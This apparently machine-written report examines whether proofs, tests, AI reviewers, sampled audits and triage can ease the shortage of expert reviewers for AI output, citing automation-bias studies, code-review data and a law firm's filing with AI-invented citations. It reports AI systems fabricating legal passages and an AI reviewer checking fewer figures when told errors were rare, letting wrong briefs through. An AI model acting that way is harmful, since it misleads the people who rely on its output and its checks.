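# Scaling human review of AI outputs in high-stakes work: whether verification can remove the expert bottleneck

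## What does expert review of AI output involve, and what could replace part of it?

Expert review means a qualified person checks an AI output before anyone relies on it. For example, a lawyer reads a brief that a model drafted, or a radiologist checks a scan that software marked as clear. Experts are scarce and their reviews take time. This creates the expert bottleneck, a limit on how much AI output an organisation can safely use.

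Suppose an insurance company has an AI system that writes 100,000 letters a year, each telling a customer whether the policy covers a claim and how much the company will pay. If a claims specialist needs five minutes to check each letter, checking them all takes about 8,300 hours, a year's work for four or five people. At a million letters a year, the company needs more than forty people, however fast the AI becomes.

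Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the scarce resource "human verification bandwidth", by which they mean the capacity to validate outcomes, audit behaviour, and underwrite meaning and responsibility.

### The four jobs of a reviewer

In those five minutes the claims specialist finds errors, judges whether the letter answers the right question, decides whether it is good enough to send, and takes responsibility for sending it.

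Most people think of checking as finding errors. The letter may cite the wrong clause or get a sum wrong, but the specialist doesn't know in advance whether there is a mistake or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that writers generally know when a piece of work is done, while people verifying it have no obvious place to stop. Checking a system that is usually right can also feel unproductive, and vigilance fades. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking.

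A letter can be free of errors and still answer the wrong question. For example, a customer might ask about a burst pipe and get a letter correctly explaining that the policy excludes floods. To catch this, the specialist has to know what the customer wanted, which the letter may not mention. Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets the user's needs.

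Whether an output is good enough depends on its use. A letter with an awkward sentence can still be sent, but one with a doubtful payment should be held back. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematics and engineering, noting that a minor error may be acceptable in a proof sketch but may cause a severe accident in production.

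Expert review also requires somebody to answer for the result. Feigh cites a problem that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation has the practical authority while the human keeps the responsibility. A signature alone doesn't fix this. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the named owner of a decision must be able to reject the work, ask for evidence or narrow its scope, since otherwise the organisation has assigned accountability without control. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that if expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI content more and approve it faster.

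### Why high stakes change the problem

Not every output needs expert review. *Automation and Validation* (Cook, 2025) contrasts a recommendation engine, where an occasional bad suggestion loses a few sales, with an aircraft collision avoidance system, where an occasional error could be catastrophic. Work is high-stakes when the harm from a single error can far outweigh the effort of the check that would have caught it.

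Serious errors are often also rare, which makes them hard to find. In *GDPval*, a test of AI models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to grade cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 lost to a human professional. The most common grade was "acceptable but subpar". Only about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who reads mostly mediocre outputs gets little practice at spotting dangerous ones. Feigh compares the task to airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones.

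Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. A radiologist who misses a tumour may learn of it only when the patient comes back with symptoms. In law the delay is shorter, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge for a court filing with case citations that an AI had made up. Lawyers from an opposing firm had discovered the errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Sullivan & Cromwell had trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The New York Times' *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports that the firm's secondary review process also failed, and that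 a database of similar incidents had grown from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year.

### The proposed substitutes

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) outlines two ways an organisation might respond to a shortage of reviewers. It can limit its output to what people can review, and pay for their judgment as skilled work. Or it can build chains of automatic checks and keep people for the uncertain or high-consequence decisions. Most current proposals lean towards automation, but they differ in which of the reviewer's jobs they would automate.

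The most ambitious substitute is the machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language and confirmed step by step by a program called a proof checker. The checker's small trusted core is called the kernel. The proof shows that an output meets a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy, written so that a machine can test or prove it. An insurance company could ask for a proof that its payment software never pays out more than the policy limit, but not for a proof that a letter is tactful. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* that AI systems deliver such proofs with their answers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, imagines programmers no longer looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler generates. Proof would then replace expert review for finding errors, but only errors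 that violate the specification.

Even with a formal proof, somebody still has to check that the specification says what people intended, a task known as specification review. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question, and warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Ahuja (2026) encountered a similar problem, though without formal proofs, in *The Checking Problem*, a test of AI tools on financial documents. One answer key listed a client as meeting legal size thresholds when the client's figures fell below them. The scoring therefore marked two models wrong for giving the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by noticing an implausible result.

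Tests and other automatic checks require less than a proof does. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A consistency check looks for something that must hold if the work is right. Cook's example is the conservation of energy in a physical calculation. Some problems also have certificates, extra evidence that makes an answer far easier to verify than to find. The insurance company could run a script that confirms that each policy number exists and that the sum in the letter matches the sum in the payment system. Checks like these take over part of the search for errors, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to write a check for. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) writes that testing provides confidence rather than the guarantee that proof provides, and that it is hard to tell how high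 that confidence is.

An AI reviewer is a model that judges or comments on another model's output. It can check for things that no exact rule captures, such as whether the letter about the burst pipe is really about floods. Its advocates therefore propose using it to find errors and, more tentatively, to judge relevance and quality. Nie and colleagues use AI reviewers to filter mathematical solutions before human experts read them. One component proposes possible errors in a solution, and another decides whether each proposed error is real and serious. On benchmarks with known answers, this left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than a method that counts repeated votes by a model. That figure measures the number of solutions, not the time experts saved, and Nie and colleagues still want experts to confirm that solutions that pass the filter are valid. Catalini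 and colleagues are more sceptical of using AI to verify AI, because models may share blind spots and so create false confidence.

In a sampled audit, experts review a random subset of outputs to estimate the overall error rate. The insurance company might have its specialists read 1,000 letters, which takes about 83 hours. The audit can show whether the letters are good enough overall, though the sample size limits how low an error rate it can establish. It doesn't help a customer whose wrong letter was outside the sample. A sampled audit therefore suits work where a known rate of error is tolerable much better than work where one error is a disaster.

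Triage uses a score to determine which cases get more, less or no expert reading. Cases that nobody reads are in effect accepted on the score alone. In Ahuja's test, reviewers had to check 100% of the output from a tool that stated no confidence in its answers, because they had no basis for skipping anything. When Ahuja required the tools to cite sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of items, and 17 of 20 set-ups met it on cases not used to set the threshold. Jarmak recommends combining triage with an audit in which people also read a sample of the cases the system did not flag, since otherwise nobody learns what it misses.

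People or firms remain responsible under all of these schemes. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to make a business of taking on that responsibility by selling insured outcomes.

### What counts as saved effort

Suppose one of these substitutes cuts the time the insurance company's specialists spend on each letter from five minutes to two. Checking time falls from about 8,300 hours to 3,300, a reduction of 5,000 hours. The expert effort saved is that reduction minus the time people spend writing and reviewing specifications, the time they spend correcting whatever fails the checks, and the harm caused by errors that now get through.

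Supervision hours are a broader measure, covering all the time people spend directing, correcting and reviewing an AI on a piece of work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work, counts an expert's time with AI in roughly this way, including setup, prompting, monitoring and waiting for the model. Automatic checks reduce only some of this time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models human effort as the sum of specifying, verifying, correcting and breaking a task into pieces. In that model, tests and proofs can cut verification sharply, but people must still specify whatever the AI cannot infer about what they want. This argument rests on assumptions rather than measurement, but it explains why a job can still take considerable human effort when checking the output takes little.

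On the 220 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, a human expert took 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, counting only the model's running time. An expert took 109 minutes to review a deliverable. When Patwardhan and colleagues included this review and assumed that the expert redoes the work whenever the model's version isn't better than a human's, the speed-up fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. The redo assumption is harsh, since many drafts need only a small repair. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if repairs took no time, reviewing every output would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. Both results are calculated from experts' self-reported working time and recorded grading time, and neither includes the harm from a catastrophic mistake.

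People's impressions of whether AI saves them time are a poor substitute for measuring it. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them faster.

Even an accurate measure of time saved doesn't show whether the reviewer caught the errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI-drafted brief, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the figures against the original filings, corrects two of them and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time but passes two wrong figures on to somebody else, who will have to deal with them later.

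To compare the two sides, Lijo proposes a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per output ÷ extra missed errors per output

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each missed error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600, minutes to deal with. For the insurance company, which saves three minutes per letter and sends one extra wrong letter per hundred, the limit is 300 minutes. The company has gained 5,000 hours and sent 1,000 more wrong letters, so it comes out ahead only if it can put each one right in under five hours. A complaint might take less time than that, but a lawsuit will take more, and errors with such serious consequences are the reason high-stakes work has reviewers.

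In practice, trading accuracy for speed can look like a poor choice. Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without the model, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. By the formula, the time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer could be undone in less than about 47 minutes.

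AI reviewers can make the same mistake. Lijo had one check 40 draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It let no errors through when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Using the time values set in the experiment, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage.

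## Why does expert re-checking fall behind AI output?

AI output can grow much faster than the time experts have for checking it. Let H be the expert hours available in a year, a the hours one check takes, and V the number of outputs. The share of outputs that experts can check is

share checked = H ÷ (a × V)

up to a maximum of 100%. The insurance company's specialists have about 8,300 hours and need five minutes per letter, so they can read all 100,000 letters. If the AI system writes a million, the same specialists can read only 10%.

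Expert review also limits how much faster each piece of work can get. Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a safety report and two hours to check one that an AI system wrote. Even if the AI wrote instantly, the engineer would still spend two hours on each report, so the work could go at most four times as fast. If the engineer also spends half an hour writing the instructions, the limit falls to 3.2 times. Lijo compares this limit to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole job.

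An office whose engineers used to write 1,000 reports a year can therefore check at most 4,000 AI-written ones. If the AI drafts 10,000, the other 6,000 either wait or go out unchecked.

The formula treats a as fixed, but it can change as AI improves. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific research, points out that checking time depends on how novel a result is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what is at stake. Better models can help with the checking, but they can also produce more material whose parts depend on each other and draw researchers into fields they know less well. In that case a rises along with V, and the share checked falls even faster.

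### An economic model of the gap

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around this problem. In its simplest form, every task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power and knowledge

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time a mistake takes to show. It is milliseconds for code that doesn't compile and years for a bad venture capital investment. A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a human worker, and can afford to verify the result when doing so costs less than its verification budget.

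As computing power grows, the cost of automation falls. If tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, doubling the computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating, until AI can do all of them. Nothing comparable lowers the cost of verification. Suppose a firm can afford to verify tasks whose mistakes show up within two months. To cover tasks whose mistakes take four months to show up, it has to double its budget or find experts with twice the experience at the same wage. More experienced experts usually cost more, and if their wages rise faster than their efficiency, verification becomes more expensive.

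Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can understate the problem because the two shares may cover different tasks. If each share is half of all tasks, the gap is zero, even if they are different halves. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because firms have an incentive to automate them anyway.

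The feedback delay is an odd way to measure the cost of a check. A lawyer might read a contract in an hour even though a flaw in it would surface only after ten years. Catalini and colleagues count all ten years because somebody is liable throughout. Their cost to verify is therefore much broader than the *a* in the throughput formula, and an organisation can't use it to work out how many reviewers to hire.

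The model also explains how experts could become scarcer. People gain experience by doing routine work or by practising, and lose it at a steady rate. In the long run,

experience = (routine work + practice) ÷ rate of loss

If AI takes over three-quarters of the routine work and no other practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by three-quarters. At the same wage and budget, the firm that could verify tasks with a two-month delay can then verify only those with a delay of about two weeks. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They add that experts' corrections become training data, so checking AI also makes it cheaper to automate the expert's job.

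Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume the two cost formulas, and they take the growth of computing power, the wage and the verification budget as given. They also assume that people do less routine work as AI does more, and that using AI to check AI makes hidden errors much worse. From this they derive that AI eventually becomes the cheaper option for every task, that the share of work both automated and verified can't exceed what people can afford to verify, and that losing routine work shrinks this share unless practice makes up for it. They don't derive that the gap must widen in the real world. In their equations, the gap narrows if budgets rise, training improves or mistakes come to light sooner, and they don't fit the model to data.

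Some evidence supports the assumption about junior work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assists it. Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI* that "the ladder is breaking." But any resulting shortage of senior reviewers would take years to appear.

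### What has happened to code review

Software is a good place to test the argument because AI agents already write a lot of code, and the website GitHub keeps public records of how people handle it. A developer or agent proposes a change in a "pull request", which other developers can comment on before somebody merges it into the project or closes it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or an AI. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, so 84% showed no sign of human review.

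Even the 84% doesn't show that people have stopped checking AI's code, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. More importantly, in projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the humans' changes. Most code got little recorded human review, whoever wrote it. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on humans' changes.

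The trend over time is also less alarming than the throughput argument suggests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged changes. The share of agent changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human changes. However, in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who reviewed the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

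Results differ in other samples. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a small tracker rather than a scholarly study, found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 merged agent changes in May and June 2026. Amplifying found that the share was 54.5% in a sample of 268 from July and August. Amplifying's samples are too small and too different from those of Agarwal and colleagues to show that review is declining again.

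Agents' changes can merge quickly even when reviewers are overwhelmed. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merge them several times faster than human changes. In Amplifying's May and June sample, the median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. But time to merge includes both waiting and reading, and a fast merge may mean that the change was simple or that nobody read it closely. The measure also leaves out changes that nobody merged, so the average can fall when reviewers give up on changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study of rejected agent pull requests in which abandonment by reviewers was among the main reasons for rejection.

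Reviewing AI-written code seems to take somewhat more work than reviewing human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that pull requests involving AI are larger and slower to review because they need more revision. Merge rates also varied by type of change in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of 33,000 agent pull requests. Documentation and build updates were the most likely to be merged, while bug fixes and performance improvements were the least likely.

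Software vendors describe the problem more dramatically. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* describes agents' changes as "saturating review bandwidth" and reports that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent. That figure doesn't measure how busy human reviewers are, and GitHub sells an AI code reviewer. Many projects may not have reached their limit yet. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that small teams running dozens of agent pull requests still kept one person involved throughout, and that few projects had used agents heavily enough to find out when that stops working.

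These studies show that projects merge a lot of AI-written code quickly, with little recorded human review. They don't show that a shortage of experts is the cause, since the same projects treat human code much the same way. Most open-source changes are also far less risky than a diagnosis or a court filing.

### How much time is left after paying for review

The Patwardhan and colleagues study of professional tasks gives the clearest example of how review eats into AI's speed. Their basic calculation is

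time with AI = model's time + review time + chance of rejection × time to do the task by hand

For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. They made the same calculation for three older OpenAI models. The table shows each option's speed relative to an unaided expert, so a figure below 1 means using AI takes longer.

| Model | Output rated better than the expert's | Counting only the model's time | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
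|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is the fastest model and the only one that makes the expert slower. Review takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a single try can save time only if the expert accepts the model's work more than 27% of the time. GPT-4o's acceptance rate is well below that. These are 2025 models, and today's are better. If a model as fast as GPT-5 produced acceptable work 80% of the time, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.1 times.

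Some of the assumptions are unfair to AI. Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts would improve their prompts after a failure and review faster with practice. The review time comes from graders who were comparing at least two pieces of work, so checking one might take less time. The calculation also includes review time for AI's work but not for the human's, although a supervisor often checks that too. If both needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's maximum speedup would rise from about 3.6 times to 4.5.

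A later study, *Joules-to-GDP*, estimated that experts working with AI took 23% less time than experts working alone, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The uncertainty range runs from 5% slower to 46% less time. An AI system working without an expert took 87% less time, so about three-quarters of the potential saving appeared only when no expert was involved.

Checking AI output takes mental effort as well as time. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer, uses the term "verification burden" for the effort of regaining authority over work that a person has partly handed to a machine but is still responsible for. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), based on interviews, describes developers whose effort had moved from writing code to checking and justifying it. One developer felt pressure to do more because AI made more possible, but still had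 to read the results "line by line", so AI had increased V for that developer without reducing a.

*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins's (2026) report on Feigh's argument, goes too far in its headline, which claims that errors are erasing any productivity gains. In one experiment that Lijo collects, people using AI finished writing tasks in 40% less time and got 18% higher grades. In another, doctors with AI took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better. Even METR's finding that AI slowed down software developers may be out of date. In its late-2025 follow-up, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, although there were only nine of them and METR warned that the sample was skewed.

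### What could keep experts from falling behind

The throughput argument has four good replies: checking often takes much less work than producing, tools can reduce that work further, better models need fewer checks, and the supply of experts can grow. These effects multiply, so experts can keep up with a tenfold rise in AI output if their total hours double, each check takes half as long, and 60% of outputs need no check. If output rises a hundredfold, the same improvements would cover only a tenth of what needs checking.

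Checking is sometimes so quick that the bottleneck hardly matters. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of protein folding and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. If a task takes 1,000 hours to do and one hour to check, full review still allows a thousandfold speed-up. But quick checks can remove the bottleneck only if they are available for the work people need done and catch the errors that matter. In the professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues studied, review took more than a quarter as long as the work.

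Tools can also reduce how much experts have to read. The citations and confidence ratings that Ahuja required let the same experts handle about twice as many documents. When the tools also checked their own work, the share needing review fell only from 49% to 44%, responses took 2.3 times as long, and the error rate exceeded the limit. Ahuja also found that calculating the review burden after the wrong answers are known understates it by a factor of about 2.7, so many claims about saved effort could be too optimistic.

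Liang argues that such tools reduce the human effort per task (a) but that total effort still grows in proportion to the amount of new work (V). Halving a offsets one doubling of V, and the next doubling requires another improvement. Tools would solve the problem permanently only if a came close to zero, for example if people could check one specification and a machine could then test a million outputs against it.

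Better models need less checking, but how much time this saves depends on the stakes. In Lijo's model, a reviewer keeps looking for a mistake until further searching isn't worth the time. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find a mistake in a draft that has one, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with one that gets through. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. At 1% this falls to under a minute, and below about 0.85% checking isn't worthwhile at all. But if a missed mistake takes 1,000 hours to deal with, the reviewer should spend about 24 minutes on each draft even when 1% contain a mistake. Checking then stops being worthwhile only below about 0.008%.

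Someone also has to show that the model is that reliable. By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts and finding no mistakes. For the 1,000-hour case, the number is about 36,000. Better models can therefore remove the need for review where mistakes do little harm long before they can do so in high-stakes work. If the error rate falls tenfold while the volume rises tenfold, the number of wrong outputs stays the same.

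The supply of expert hours can grow too. Agarwal and colleagues observed a fall in unreviewed agent code, which suggests that projects can find more time for review when they want to, although it doesn't show how carefully people read. Firms can pay more, move experts from producing work to checking it, and train new ones. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI simulations to give juniors the practice they no longer get from routine work. They see a limit to this, because AI can also learn to do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. For H to keep up on its own, the number of qualified people would have to grow as fast as AI output. That is plausible for an insurance company that needs ten times as many claims specialists, but much less so in professions where training takes a decade.

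## How many errors do experts catch when they check everything?

Even if the insurance company hired enough specialists to read every letter, some errors would get through. The share depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the specialists catch:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share caught)

If 2% of 100,000 letters contain an error and the specialists catch 60% of those errors, they correct 1,200 letters, and 800 (0.8% of the total) still go out wrong.

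The 60% is only an illustration. Researchers get real figures by giving experts AI output with known errors and counting how many the experts miss. Much of this work comes from medicine, so it is only indirect evidence about lawyers, programmers or claims specialists.

### When the AI suggests the wrong answer

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating for 79.7% of scans when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,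 the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience helped, but even the best group misrated more than half of the wrongly labelled scans. But a wrong rating isn't always a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63.3% of scans with or without AI. But each group made only 30 of these readings with AI, too few to establish that false alarms don't affect experts.

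An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. This study was also small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases with many AI errors.

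Similar problems arise with written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got the original recommendations, while the other got versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second.

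The 76.1% is an average across cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right only about 62% of the time on the three with flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may be larger still.

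Experts may still make fewer mistakes overall with a good AI system than without one, even if they are poor at catching the system's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

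### Why errors get past reviewers

One reason is that checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with finding growths in images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

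Fluent writing may make errors even harder to catch. When a junior colleague is unsure of something, the draft often shows it through a vague argument, an incomplete reference or a note in the margin, and an experienced reviewer knows to look harder there. AI-written text can be equally polished where it is right and where it is wrong, which gives the reviewer fewer clues about where to look. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this.

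Rare errors are also harder to catch, as in Feigh's example of airport screening. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A claims specialist who checks 12 letters an hour comes across an error about every four hours if 2% of letters are wrong. If only 0.1% are wrong, the average wait is 83 hours, or more than two working weeks, and it's hard to keep reading carefully after finding nothing for that long.

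A better model can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate halves to 1% but the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 20%, the company still sends out 0.8% of its letters with an error. Most experiments can't show how far detection would fall in practice, because they include so many errors. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of their test scans, and the trial in Pakistan gave one group flawed advice in half the cases. Reviewers who often see errors may be more alert than they would be at work.

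Reviewers can also miss errors of a kind they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment, with no AI involved, in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, in the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Similarly, a claims specialist concentrating on the sums could miss that a letter answers the wrong question.

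Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI became part of routine work, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

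Review works well in other settings. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. These errors were common, so reviewers had reason to expect them, and a misheard word often looks out of place. Clinicians checking notes on their own patients can also compare the notes with what they remember. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

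### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Errors got through several layers of review in a motion that Sullivan & Cromwell filed on April 9, 2026, in the bankruptcy of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the errors a week later. The firm apologised that month, and Dietderich explained the errors in a letter to the judge (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

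The firm had strong safeguards on paper. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked whether they had. The office manual required them to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program. The firm had a separate process for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI had produced them.

Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" in preparing the motion, but didn't say who had ignored them or why. The citation review missed both the invented material and other errors that seemed to come at least partly from people.

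The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Some corrections replace page numbers or dates, and others change quotations. The New York Times counted around three dozen errors in the firm's list and reported that a number of them involved apparently imaginary passages from real cases. A reviewer would have missed those unless they looked for the passages in the cases, rather than only confirming that each case existed.

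The firm then rechecked its other filings in the case. It found no more AI errors, but five other documents contained mistakes that it believed had nothing to do with AI, including wrong paragraph numbers and a confusion between a statute and a procedural rule. Outsiders can't work out from this case what share of errors the firm normally catches, because they don't know how many its reviewers corrected before filing.

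### Do experts do better with human work?

If experts miss as many errors in human work as in AI work, their failures with AI are a weaker argument against using it. The most direct comparison comes from breast screening, where two people often read each scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers on scans from 220 women. The first reader was sometimes another radiologist and sometimes an AI system. The table combines results for both kinds of first reader and counts each breast separately.

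| First reader's result | Second reader agreed | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 201 | 193 |
| Found a cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Correctly found no cancer | 943 | 55 |

The second readers caught 38% of the missed cancers and 49% of the false alarms, correcting almost half of the 446 errors. But they also turned 68 correct results into wrong ones, so the number of errors fell by only about a third, to 301.

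Second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of human first readers. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first reads that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first read came from AI, mainly because the second readers removed the AI's false alarms. With a human first reader, the share of cancers found rose from 84.3% to 90.7% after the second reading. With AI, it rose only from 83.6% to 85.2%. The radiologists showed no sign of being better at finding cancers missed by the AI than those missed by a human, although the numbers are small.

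In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar amount. People seem to be bad at rejecting wrong advice, whatever its source.

These comparisons partly support the reply, since they suggest that an expert checking an AI draft does about as well as one checking a colleague's draft. But in many jobs the alternative to AI is an expert doing the work alone. The eye-tracking study found that readers caught far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they hadn't seen its output. A firm that replaces a lawyer's own research with a review of AI research could similarly end up with more missed material, even if the lawyer reviews AI and human drafts equally well.

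### What helps reviewers catch more

Training people to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. Sullivan & Cromwell's training warned lawyers about invented citations and described what had happened to others who filed them. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. Neither case had an untrained comparison group, so training may help somewhat, but it leaves many errors.

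A simple way to help reviewers catch more errors is to tell them who produced the work they are checking. In the breast-screening experiment, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

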